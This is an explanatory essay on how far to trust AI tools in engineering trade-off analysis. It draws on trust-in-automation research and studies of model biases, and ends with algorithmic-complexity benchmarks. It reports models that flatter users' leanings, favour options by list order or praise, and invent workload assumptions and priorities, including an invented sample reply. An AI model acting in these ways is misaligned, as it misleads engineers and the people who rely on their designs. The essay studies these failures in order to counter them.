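# Whether to trust AI tools for engineering trade-off analysis, and how to calibrate that trust

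## What an engineering trade-off analysis claims, and what calibrated trust means

An engineering trade-off analysis compares design alternatives in which a gain on one criterion means a loss on another. A bridge designer might compare steel with concrete, and a programmer might compare two ways of storing data. Engineers have long made such comparisons with spreadsheets and committees. Many now ask a large language model, a program that generates text from a written request, and within seconds get a page that reads like the work of an experienced colleague. Whether to act on that page is partly a question of trust in automation, which psychologists and human-factors researchers were studying long before language models existed. It also depends on what the page contains, because a trade-off analysis mixes statements that need different kinds of evidence.

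### Alternatives, criteria and weights

Systems engineers call a formal trade-off analysis a trade study. *Decision Management*, an article by Chilli, Roedler and colleagues in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge, describes it as the decision method systems engineers use most, and says it seeks the alternative that best balances competing objectives. The article quotes the decision analyst Ralph Keeney on what makes this difficult: "how much less would you accept to achieve how much more?"

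An alternative is one of the designs under comparison. A criterion is a quality on which to judge them, such as speed, memory, cost or safety. NASA's *Decision Analysis*, a section of the agency's systems engineering handbook, asks for criteria that are objective, measurable and able to tell the alternatives apart. Some criteria are mandatory, and an alternative that fails one of those drops out however well it does elsewhere. The rest trade against each other through weights. A weight is the share of importance that a criterion gets when someone combines the scores. In the common additive model each alternative receives a value v on each criterion, say from 0 to 100, and its total is

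V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ, where the weights w add up to 1.

Chilli and colleagues require a criterion's weight to reflect its range across the alternatives as well as its importance. Cost may matter a great deal to a company, but if the alternatives differ by a few dollars, cost deserves little weight in that choice.

The order of the steps matters too. MITRE's *The Trade Study Process* (2021) lists nine steps, with weighting the criteria fifth and evaluating the alternatives seventh. A team that fixes its weights before it sees any scores cannot adjust them later to favour one alternative.

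Trade-off analysis still requires judgment, and two competent analyses can disagree even when no AI is involved. In NASA's *Survey of Trade Study Methods* (2016), analysts applied three established scoring methods to one study of green vehicles. One method ranked the electric car first, and the other two ranked the hybrid first. The analysts chose the hybrid, noting that the electric car's range was only 100 miles. So a disagreement between a model and an engineer does not by itself mean that either has made a mistake.

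### Big-O notation

Comparisons of software often depend on algorithmic complexity, which is how the number of steps or the memory an algorithm needs grows with the size of its input. Programmers write it in big-O notation. If n is the number of items and f(n) the number of steps, then f(n) = O(g(n)), read "f of n is big-O of g of n", means that from some size onward f never exceeds a fixed multiple of g. Formally, there are positive constants c and k such that 0 ≤ f(n) ≤ c·g(n) for every n ≥ k. O(1) means that the number of steps stays under a fixed limit however much data there is, and O(n) means that it grows at most in proportion to the data. O(log n) lies between the two, and an algorithm whose steps grow logarithmically does only a fixed amount of extra work each time the data doubles. The notation deliberately drops constants. Rosalind's *Big O Notation*, a teaching page, compares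 an algorithm that takes n² steps with one that takes 2n + 20. At n = 5 the first takes fewer steps, 25 against 30, but at n = 6 it takes 36 against 32, and the gap then widens without limit. Such a bound can therefore show which algorithm takes fewer steps on large enough inputs, but not how large those inputs must be or how many seconds either algorithm will take. It is also only an upper limit, so 3n + 4 is O(n) but also O(n²), though the second bound is less useful.

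### The example: 10 million records

An engineer might have to choose between a hash table and a balanced search tree for a service that holds 10 million records in memory, each with a key such as an order number. Most requests fetch one record by its key. Some are range queries, which ask for every record whose key lies between two values.

A hash table applies a function to the key to get a bucket number, so the program goes straight to the right place, but the records are in no useful order. A balanced search tree keeps the keys sorted. Each comparison sends the search left or right, and the tree rearranges itself as records arrive so that no branch grows far longer than the others. Searching 10 million records takes a couple of dozen comparisons.

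Textbook advice on choosing between a hash table and a balanced search tree is simple. A University of Cambridge table for the Java language lists lookup as O(1) in the hash version and O(log n) in the tree version. UT Austin's *Hash Tables in Java* uses the same figures to recommend the hash table unless the program needs the items in sorted order. Range queries do need sorted order, so the rule favors the tree. Database designers face a similar choice. PostgreSQL's *Index Types* lists B-trees, relatives of the balanced search tree, as the default index because they fit the most common situations, and they handle both range queries and exact matches. But the rule of thumb doesn't account for how often range queries occur or how long users are willing to wait for one.

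Suppose the engineer describes the service to a model and asks which structure to use. The following reply is an invented example, written to resemble an ordinary one.

> A hash table finds a single record in O(1) time on average, while a balanced search tree needs O(log n). For a range query, the hash table has to scan all n records, which takes O(n) time, while the tree needs O(log n + m), where m is the number of records returned. On a typical server, a lookup should take about 100 nanoseconds with the hash table and about 1 microsecond with the tree. Since your service mostly performs single-record lookups, range queries will be too rare to affect overall performance. Lookup speed should therefore carry the greatest weight. I recommend the hash table.

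### Five kinds of claim

All six sentences have the same even tone, but they differ in what would prove them wrong and who could find out. The last column of the table includes the responsible engineer, the named person accountable for the design decision.

| Kind of claim | In the invented reply | What would show it false | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivable | The four growth rates | A case in which the algorithm takes more steps than the bound allows | Anyone able to follow the derivation |
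| Measurable | 100 nanoseconds against 1 microsecond | Timings of both structures on the service's own hardware and data | Whoever can run the test there |
| Contextual | Range queries are too rare to matter | The request log, or a requirement that the model never received | The people who run and use the service |
| Priority | Lookup speed matters most | A different ranking from the person entitled to set it | The responsible engineer, after asking those the service is for |
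| Recommendation | Use the hash table | An error in the other claims big enough to reverse the order | The responsible engineer, with the other findings in hand |

The derivable claims are the safest, but even they depend on conditions. Android Developers' *HashMap*, the reference page for a widely used hash table, specifies constant-time lookup on the assumption that the hash function spreads the elements properly among the buckets. If most keys land in one bucket, a simple hash table has to search that bucket record by record, and the O(1) bound fails. The invented reply reduces this condition to the words "on average". Someone has to test whether this service's order numbers spread well, because no derivation can settle that.

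The latency figures (latency is the time between a request and its answer) have a different weakness. NASA's handbook calls for operational definitions, meaning repeatable and measurable numbers. "About 100 nanoseconds on a typical server" is not one, because anyone defending the figure can blame a contrary result on an untypical server. It becomes testable once someone specifies the processor, the record size, the number of simultaneous requests, and whether the figure is an average or the time for the slowest one per cent of requests.

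The contextual sentence is the most harmful, and a reader could easily miss it. The engineer mentioned "some" range queries, and the reply turned "some" into "too rare". Suppose the invented latencies are right, so that the hash table saves 0.9 microseconds per lookup, and that a full scan takes 10 nanoseconds per record. One range query over 10 million records then takes a tenth of a second, about as much time as the hash table saves over 110,000 lookups. If range queries that return only a few records make up more than roughly one request in 110,000, the tree takes less time in total. At one request in a hundred, the hash table would take something like a thousand times as long as the tree. If the service already exists, the engineer can count the requests in its log in an afternoon. Otherwise, the engineer has to rely on a forecast. *Analysis and Selection between Alternative Solutions*,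 by Adcock, Wells and colleagues, lists uncertain data of this sort among the standing limits of trade-off studies, and gives the example of having to predict five years of inflation to estimate a maintenance cost.

Priorities are harder to establish, because no timing can refute "lookup speed matters most". As an invented but plausible example, the hash table scores 100 for lookups and 0 for range queries, and the tree scores 60 and 100. With weight w on lookups and 1 − w on range queries, the hash table totals 100w and the tree 100 − 40w. The hash table comes first only if w is above 5/7, about 0.71, so setting w at 0.8 more or less decides the choice. NASA's handbook describes decision analysis as a way to find the alternative that best carries out the decision-maker's priorities, so the weight has to come from that person. A model can guess the weight, but the guess is wrong if the responsible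 engineer holds a different view. The guess can also go wrong in the way Chilli and colleagues warn about, by ignoring how widely the alternatives differ on a criterion. If every request already spends a millisecond on the network, a difference of 0.9 microseconds between the structures is under a thousandth of the delay a user experiences, and lookup speed hardly deserves the greatest weight, however important speed may be in general. If the service has to answer every range query within 50 milliseconds, that criterion is mandatory, and a hash table that needs 100 milliseconds is ruled out whatever the weights.

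The recommendation adds no evidence to the claims beneath it, and it can stay the same even if some of them are wrong. The latencies, for example, could be off by half without changing which structure ranks first. NASA's handbook treats uncertainty as important only if reducing it could change the ranking. When it could, the handbook tells analysts to present every closely ranked alternative to the decision-maker, who can choose any of them or ask for others. It also calls for recording the final decision and its rationale separately from the recommendation. The invented reply ends with a single confident line and doesn't mention that the ranking might be close.

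Sorting sentences this way can't reveal what the output leaves out. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of lawyers' and courts' use of AI, separates errors of commission, such as a fabricated citation, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent that the draft never mentions. Reviewers can check the first kind against a record, but nothing in the output points to the second, and Williams holds that only redoing the work will find it. The invented reply omits memory as a criterion, and it omits a third alternative, which is to keep a hash table and a sorted index side by side. That would make both kinds of request fast but use more memory and slow down writes. Williams's conclusion is probably a little too strong for trade studies. A team that has listed its alternatives and criteria beforehand, as MITRE advises, can check the model's answer against the list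 and find what the model missed, except for anything the team missed too.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Much of the later research takes its vocabulary from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of work on autopilots, process control and similar systems. The review defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the machine produces. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator can therefore trust a controller and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it is worth.

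People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. An engineer two days from a release may doubt every number in an AI tool's comparison but still build the hash table it recommends, because nobody has time to run a test. A questionnaire would record low trust even though the engineer relied fully on the comparison. Raees and Papangelis therefore argue for judging people's use of AI by what they do with correct and incorrect advice, rather than by their trust scores.

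On that basis, appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting right output. Williams describes reliance on a given tool for a given task with two rates: how often people accept correct output, and how often they catch incorrect output. Both rates are needed, because someone who accepts everything has a perfect first rate and a second rate of zero, while someone who rejects everything has the reverse. Accepting everything from a model that is usually right can produce good results for quite a while, but Raees and Papangelis do not call this appropriate reliance, because the person is merely complying.

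Experimenters often define over-reliance and under-reliance more narrowly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) considers cases where the user decides before seeing the AI's advice, and either the user or the AI is wrong. If the user was right, keeping the original decision counts as correct self-reliance and changing it counts as over-reliance. If the AI was right, changing the decision counts as correct reliance on the AI, and keeping it counts as what the study calls incorrect self-reliance, a form of under-reliance. This scheme misses a common case in engineering. An engineer with no prior opinion about the tree's latency who copies down a wrong figure has over-relied in the ordinary sense, but isn't counted because no decision changed. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, so findings about how well people tell good advice from bad may not carry over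 to specialists judging claims in their own field.

### Calibrated trust

Lee and See use calibration for the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can actually do. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and it leads to misuse. Their cases include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned while the crew failed to intervene; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Trust that falls short of capability is distrust, and it leads to disuse, as in the paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and threw away much of the benefit. (Confidence calibration is a separate idea, the match between the probability a model states and how often it is right.)

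Trust needs more than a good average match with capability, and Lee and See add two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in what the system can do barely changes the person's trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system at the right time. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each sub-function and mode according to its capabilities, instead of making a single judgement about the whole system. With high temporal specificity, trust changes when a new situation changes what the system can do. For a language model, that might mean a new version, or a move from a data structure common in textbooks to one that appears in only a few obscure papers.

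Functional specificity matters most for trade-off analysis, and it is also the hardest to achieve with a language model. Lopez and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, stress that users need an accurate picture of how a system divides into components, which they build from its interface and from using it. An autopilot has named modes and switches, but a chat window offers very little to build that picture from. A well-documented growth rate and a latency that nobody measured can appear in the same paragraph and the same typeface. Engineers can work around this by sorting the output into the five kinds of claim themselves. They could then reasonably place a good deal of trust in a model's statements about standard growth rates, much less in its latency figures, and almost none in its assumptions about a workload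 that nobody described to it.

Lee and See also name three bases for trust. Performance is the system's record, process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation, and purpose is what its designers built it for. Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. Most engineers cannot usefully inspect a language model's process, so they have to rely on its performance alone, often measured on other tasks. Derivable claims are an exception, because if the reply includes the derivation, the engineer can check the argument without having to judge the model.

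### Why "should AI be trusted?" has no single answer

The hypothetical reply contains correct bounds, a guessed latency and a made-up priority. A reader who trusts AI tools in general would accept the guess and the made-up priority, while one who distrusts them would discard the correct bounds. Averaging accuracy across the reply doesn't help either. A reader could find most of its six sentences correct and still build the wrong thing, because the recommendation depends on the sentence about range queries, which is a guess.

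The answer also depends on what happens to the output next. In *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object to treating trust as one measurable property of a system. Their example is a patch that fixes a failing test. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, it mainly needs to be correct and fit the surrounding code. If an agent commits the same patch without review, the main concern is how severe a failure would be, because nobody will notice a subtle fault until the software breaks in use. Similarly, they argue that an assumption in an architecture document does no harm during discussion but becomes critical once someone writes code that relies on it. "Range queries will be too rare" is one such assumption. Somebody in a design meeting may well ask how rare, but a coding agent given the assumption in its instructions turns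 it into a hash table, which later programs come to depend on.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, go further and question whether calibration is the right idea for many decisions. Calibrating trust assumes that somebody can judge whether the output was correct, that the standard for judging it stays the same, and that the goals and alternatives are already fixed. These conditions hold in what decision theorists call small-world problems. In large-world problems, the goals and options are themselves uncertain, and a conversation with an AI may change what the person wants, which changes the standard. Benk and Sokol argue that researchers have applied calibration to problems it doesn't suit, not that trust is irrelevant.

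This objection applies more to some of the five kinds of claim than to others. It hardly applies to growth rates and latencies, where there is a fact to be right about. It does apply to priorities, because an engineer who has not decided how much range queries matter has nothing to check the model's weight against and may simply adopt it. The responsible engineer can partly fix this by writing the weights down before asking. "Lookup speed matters most" can then be compared with that record, so accepting it can again be right or wrong.

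## Asking for a comparison without steering the answer

Even once the weights are on paper, how the engineer words the question can change the model's recommendation. "Should I use a hash table or a balanced search tree?" names the hash table first, and "I'm leaning towards a hash table, does that make sense?" reveals a preference. Neither detail affects which structure the service needs, but in experiments published since 2025, details like these changed what models recommended, sometimes by a lot. Few of the experiments dealt with engineering, and several used small or older models, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it will.

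### The order of the options

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) measured how the order of options affects the choices of AI agents, which are models that act by calling other programs. In each trial, an agent received a request, such as a question about the weather, and had to call exactly one of two tools based on their written descriptions. Wang ran every trial in both orders. The main tests used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. When the descriptions were identical, each model was about 72 percentage points more likely to pick a tool when it was listed first than when it was listed second.

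The result was even more lopsided when the two descriptions covered the same function in neutral words, with no praise or technical specification. GPT-5.4-mini picked a given tool 86% of the time when it came first and 8% when it came second. Wang calculated this split from three kinds of task after seeing the data. On two other kinds, held back until the analysis was fixed, the figures were 67% and 37%. GPT-5.4-nano's gap also shrank, from 76% when first and 29% when second to 55% and 50%. The direction of the bias isn't safe to assume either, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the second tool 79% of the time in earlier exploratory trials with identical neutral descriptions.

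Order mattered most when the agent had little other basis for choosing. If one weather tool covered only the United States and the user asked about Nairobi, GPT-5.4-nano picked the right tool in either order. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that position had little effect. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro sets of five options in which one was slightly but definitely better, such as a job candidate who met three requirements where the others met two. Moving a weaker option to the first or last place changed accuracy by a few points at most. These models are older than Wang's but larger, so size may explain part of the difference. The other likely reason is that Tang's options had a right answer. Engineers tend to ask for a trade-off analysis when the alternatives look close, which is when order is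 most likely to determine the answer.

### Praise and brand names

Wang also added unverifiable praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". With four such phrases together, GPT-5.4-nano picked the praised tool 96% of the time, up from 53%, and GPT-5.4-mini picked it 90% of the time, up from 47%. A real specification, such as the resolution of the forecast grid, had only about as much effect as a single superlative.

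Praise sometimes led the models to pick a tool that could not do the job, but only when the tool's numeric limit was too small. In those cases, praise raised the rate at which GPT-5.4-nano picked the tool from 16% to 51%, and GPT-5.4-mini's rate from 0% to 21%. Neither model ever picked a tool that lacked the necessary region or language. In the worst case, the file was 300 megabytes and the tools' limits were 5 megabytes and 2 gigabytes. GPT-5.4-nano chose the 5-megabyte tool in half the trials without praise and in 80% with it. Wang compared numeric limits with other kinds after collecting the data, and the comparison covers only a handful of applications. It is still relevant to engineering, where constraints are mostly numbers, often in mixed units.

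Brand names and popularity had similar effects on larger models. Tang and colleagues asked models to pick the best of several academic papers, using reviewers' scores as the standard. Attaching a famous laboratory's name to a weaker paper cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 95% to 57%, and GPT-4o's from 94% to 84%. A claim of 12,000 GitHub stars cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 92.5% to 67%. Anyone comparing software libraries will come across star counts. They have some value, because a popular library may be easier to get help with, but an engineer who cares about that can make support a criterion and look for direct evidence of it.

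False endorsements misled the models less when the best option was well ahead of the others. In Tang and colleagues' recruitment test, a false endorsement cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 85% to 73.5% when the best candidate met one more requirement than the others. When the best candidate met two more, accuracy stayed near 99%.

Telling a model to beware of sales language works less reliably than deleting it. In Wang's exploratory trials, a warning changed the choices of only one model in five. A warning worked better in Tang and colleagues' test of GPT-4o on paper review, where it reduced the damage from a famous name from 10 points to 3.5. GPT-5.4-nano picked the tool with an adequate numeric limit in 49% of trials when the other tool was praised and in 84% when the praise was deleted. Also putting each tool's limit in a labelled field raised that to 88%. So before pasting two vendors' product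 pages into a prompt, an engineer should cut them down to figures.

### Gains and losses

"This migration has an 80% chance of finishing overnight" and "this migration has a 20% chance of not finishing overnight" describe the same risk. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models treat such pairs alike. The researchers wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, gave each four different probabilities, and worded each version as a gain, as a loss and neutrally. They asked seven models whether to take a proposed action, and the models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

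Switching between gain and loss wording changed the answer in 32.4% of cases. The rate was 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and between 21.6% and 33.4% for the other six models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. Reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.63%. But if an engineer's prompt demands a choice between two designs, the model can't answer "uncertain", so the same sensitivity might instead change which design it picks.

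Asking the same question again would have missed most of this. In a follow-up with three of the models, repeats of the same wording disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons, while answers to opposite wordings disagreed in 34.3%. Stating both the chance of success and the chance of failure worked best, cutting changes from 34.2% to 6.7%. Telling the models to look past the wording and use the underlying probabilities cut them only to 22.8%. Zhang and colleagues add that consistent advice can still be bad, and most of their scenarios had no agreed right answer.

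### What the user seems to want

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to favour what the user seems to believe or prefer beyond what the evidence supports. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured the slant in a model's advice and its effect on people. Their 1,510 participants each worked through ten of thirty decision tasks, mostly from economics, such as dividing money between savings and shares. After saying which way they were leaning, participants either decided alone or first chatted for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Each chat opened with a prewritten message stating the participant's leaning, which the participant could edit. In half the chats, the chatbot also had a hidden instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

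To measure the slant, the researchers drew up a list of 201 considerations, each favouring one side of a decision. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, marked which of them the chatbot had raised in each conversation, and its ratings correlated strongly with those of human assistants. In ordinary chats, 62% of the considerations supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% in chats with the hidden instruction. These chats used two older models. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 others, including leading models of September 2026, and every one raised more supporting considerations than opposing ones. They found no significant trend since 2024.

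Ordinary chats brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with people who decided alone. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the chats to push them further apart. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute these results to people learning something from the advice and allowing for the flattery they are used to.

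That is fairly good news for someone who chats with a model and then decides, though none of the tasks involved engineering. But if an engineer copies the model's pros and cons into a design document, the list will lean towards the engineer's own view, and colleagues who never saw the prompt can't correct for that.

### When deferring to the user is right

Some deference is useful. A model that had assumed almost no range queries should change its answer if the engineer reports that they make up 2% of requests. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that sycophancy about facts is this ordinary updating carried too far, with the model giving too much weight to the user's unsupported opinion. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions along with a claim that a certain answer was right,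 and varied who made the claim. The models followed credible sources, such as a reference work or a lookup tool, more often than the user. Telling a model that the user would never see its answer made little difference, which is evidence against the view that it was only seeking approval.

The models that adopted fewer of the user's suggestions also adopted fewer suggestions from a credible source. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. In half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, so Opus 5 was steadier partly because it did not adopt good corrections.

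Shapira and colleagues then found 1,000 parameters, out of billions, that supported sycophantic answers in each of two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and set them to zero. Llama then gave in to the user on 37.5% of test questions instead of 57.4%, and its scores on most general tests barely changed. But it also responded less to reliable corrections. When a reliable source corrected one of its wrong answers, the shift towards the right answer fell from 6.14 to 2.86 in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability for an answer divided by the probability against it. Qwen showed the same pattern, with a smaller proportional loss. Prompts that warned models against sycophancy also made them less responsive to both users and credible sources.

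An instruction like "be sceptical of everything I tell you" may therefore lead a model to discount the request log along with the engineer's hunch. Leaving the hunch out avoids the problem, because the prompt then contains only things the model should use. Priorities differ from hunches because the responsible engineer has the authority to set them, so a model that accepts "memory matters more than speed here" is not being sycophantic.

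### Default technologies

A model can also favour some options without any steering from the user. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, asked eight models to start five software projects for which Python is a poor fit, such as a low-latency trading platform. The models used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety. On smaller Python tasks they overused NumPy, a popular numerical library, including it in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the figures are out of date. The study also found that what a model recommended when asked to rank the options was a weak guide to what it used when it wrote the code, a finding worth retesting on current models. An engineer who accepts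 a model's comparison and then has it write the code should check that the code uses the option it recommended.

More recent agents also have defaults. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests, such as "i need a database, what should i use", running it on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Among responses with an identifiable main choice, the agent chose GitHub Actions for 94% of automated build-and-test setups, Stripe for 91% of payment systems and PostgreSQL for 58% of databases. In 12 of the 20 categories, it often wrote its own solution instead of choosing a product. Its choices were 76% stable across five phrasings of a request and varied more with the project than with the phrasing. For deployment, it always chose Vercel for JavaScript projects and mostly Railway for Python ones.

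AI agents may choose a tool by default because it is good. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of a tool's quality from those of its frequency in the training data. Amplifying, the group that published their survey, elsewhere calls training data the biggest driver, and notes that agents' defaults shifted from the testing tool Jest to its newer rival Vitest as the training data got newer. That shift is consistent with Amplifying's explanation, but it could also have happened because Vitest is better and developers noticed.

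### A procedure for asking

These results support a way of asking that takes perhaps an hour the first time.

1. Describe the workload and the hard limits in numbers, using the same units throughout.
2. Fix the criteria and their weights before naming any option. A model can usefully criticise the list at this stage, because it has no candidate to defend.
3. Describe every option under the same headings and at about the same length. Replace product names with neutral labels, remove praise, and state both sides of any probability.
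4. Leave out your preference, including hints such as "we've already started on" or "is there any reason not to". Keep the measurements in.
5. Ask in both orders, several times each, opening a new conversation every time so that no earlier answer is in view. With three or more options, rotate them so that each appears in every position.
6. In separate conversations, ask for the strongest case for each option.
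7. Count how often the winner changes with the order.

Neutral labels prevent the model from mentioning a specific library's known faults. It makes sense to ask about the named products first, check the facts in the answer, and include those facts in the labelled version. The strongest-case step is an inference from Conlon and Schwardmann's result. If a model tends to leave out arguments against the user's leaning, explicitly asking for them should bring some back, but their experiment did not test this.

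For the service with 10 million records, the prompt might read as follows.

> A service holds 10 million records in memory. In last month's log, 98% of requests fetched one record by its key, and 2% asked for every record with a key between two values. Every request must finish within 50 milliseconds. Among designs that meet this limit, average response time matters most, then memory. Option A puts each record in a bucket computed from its key. Option B keeps the keys sorted in a tree that rebalances itself. Which option fits better? Which of these facts, if it changed, would reverse your answer?

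Any capable model will recognise the options here as a hash table and a balanced search tree, so the labels hide little. They are more useful when the options are commercial databases. The 50-millisecond limit largely decides this comparison, because a range query on option A would take an estimated 100 milliseconds. An engineer who has that estimate should include it in the prompt with the limit, though that leaves little for the model to work out.

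### Reading twenty runs

Suppose the engineer had left out the 2% figure and the 50-millisecond limit, and had run that vaguer prompt 20 times, ten times with each option listed first. In this invented example, the tool picks option A in 9 of the 10 runs that list it first and in 3 of the 10 that list it second.

The hash table won 90% of the runs when it came first and 30% when it came second, a position effect of 60 points. Its overall total of 12 wins in 20, or 60%, looks like a mild preference, but whichever option came first won 16 of the 20 runs, nine for the hash table and seven for the tree. If the engineer had used only one order, the result would have looked clear either way, at 90% for the hash table or 70% for the tree. If the engineer pairs each run in one order with a run in the other, the winner changes in six or eight of the ten pairs, depending on how the runs are paired.

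Ten runs in each order is a small sample, but probably enough to show that order affects the answer. If order made no difference, a gap this wide would appear about 2% of the time. The evidence that the model tends to choose A is much weaker, since a fair coin lands heads at least 12 times in 20 about a quarter of the time.

The same average can come from quite different behaviour, as these invented results show.

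| A wins when first | A wins when second | Average | Position effect | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 60% | 60 points | Order is deciding the answer |
| 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 60% | 0 points | The model has no settled choice, and order is not the reason |
| 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 95% | 10 points | The choice is stable, whether right or wrong |

In the first case the engineer should not build the hash table on the strength of a 60% vote. The prompt probably lacks a fact that would separate the options, and the sensible response is to find that fact and ask again. More runs of the same prompt would only measure the position effect more precisely. (Repetition can also serve as a rough measure of a model's confidence, but here its purpose is to tell the effect of order from ordinary variation.)

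The third case is the easiest to misread, because a model that always recommends the most popular technology will also pass the order test. The engineer can check for this by changing the workload so that the other option should be the better choice, for instance by making half of all requests range queries. If the model still recommends the hash table, its answer doesn't depend on the workload, and getting that answer twenty times is no stronger evidence than getting it once.

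## Checking claims about algorithmic complexity

The growth rates were the safest claims in the invented reply, partly because textbooks have printed them for decades. Engineers usually ask about less familiar code, such as a function a colleague wrote last year, or five such functions run one after another. Models get the growth rate of that kind of code wrong often enough to justify a check.

### Single programs

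*CodeComplex* (Baik, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,900 Java and 4,900 Python programs that people wrote for programming contests. Three annotators sorted them into seven classes of growth, from constant to exponential, and GPT-4 chose the right class for 56.9% of the test programs. Across models, logarithmic loops caused the most errors. Such a loop typically halves the remaining work at each pass instead of reducing it by one, but its code looks much like that of a linear loop. In one reply printed in the paper, a model correctly identified that a binary search takes O(log n), that the program calls it only once and that everything else takes constant time, but then classified the whole program as linear.

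*BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) labels each program's time complexity by running the code instead of reading it. Its software feeds a Python program larger and larger inputs, records the time at each size, and picks the growth curve that fits best, with some preference for simple curves. The researchers showed 14 models contest problems, each with a human solution, and asked for the solution's growth rate. The best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, was right 64.2% of the time, while answering O(n) to everything would have scored 39.5%.

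That 64.2% probably overstates the models' ability. When the researchers counted only the most efficient class of solution to each problem, answering O(n) every time scored 68.5%, and the best model scored only 75.4%. Many problems had several solutions with different growth rates, and the best model got all of a problem's rates right for only 41.4% of problems. A model would show this pattern if it matched famous problems to their usual efficient solutions, and an engineer's own code may well not use those solutions.

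Predicting how memory use grows was even harder. The best score was 47.7%, compared with 45.4% for always answering O(n). The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact figures are out of date, but an engineer who cares about memory should check claims about it at least as carefully as claims about time.

### Chains of functions

*CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, October 2026) is a newer test that used stronger models. It joined 277 Python functions from CodeComplex into chains, so that the output of one function became the input of the next. Each model received 80 programs at each of four lengths and had to give the growth rate of each whole program. The models had one call per program, no tools and a limit of 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. The prompt asked for one of seven labels and nothing else.

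| Functions in the chain | GPT-5.6-Sol | Kimi-K3 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.8% | 63.8% | 53.8% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 60.0% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 48.8% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 35.0% | 38.8% | 1.3% |

Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, mostly ran out of time on the chains. The two larger models, from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, stayed within the limits but gave more wrong answers as the chains grew. Each level had 80 programs, and the two larger models' scores differed by three or four programs at one function and at ten, too few to say which model is better.

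Chains of operations are hard to analyze because each stage can change the size of the next stage's input. Sorting m items takes about m log m steps. If the previous stage turns n records into n² pairs, the sort takes n² log(n²) = 2n² log n steps, which is O(n² log n). With 1,000 records, sorting the records themselves takes about 10,000 steps, while sorting the million pairs takes about 20 million. The line of code that calls the sort doesn't show this difference. A mistake about the size of an early stage's output also makes the assumed input size wrong for every later stage.

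The ten-function scores probably understate how well models do on ordinary code. Fang and colleagues excluded every chain whose overall complexity matched that of its highest-complexity function, because a model could answer those without following the data through the chain. Only 3.6% of the candidate ten-function chains remained. In everyday programs, the highest-complexity function often determines the total, so a model that only looks for the worst loop will do fine on those.

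### Could the labels be wrong?

GPT-5.6-Sol missed 25 of the 80 single functions, surprisingly many for such a strong model. Some of those misses may be due to errors in the answer key.

The most likely fault is missing information. Baik and colleagues describe a short program that loops over its input. It looks linear, but the contest problem fixes the input at three items, so the correct label is constant. They say that the code alone is sometimes not enough to determine the complexity class, and the first version of the dataset's paper, by Baik, Jeon and colleagues (2024), had already warned that a missing specification could make an assessment wrong. Fang and colleagues nevertheless showed models the code without the problem statement. A model that calls such a program linear has reasoned correctly but is marked wrong. Chambon and colleagues, whose software may enlarge inputs past the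 problem's stated limits, would probably have labelled it linear too.

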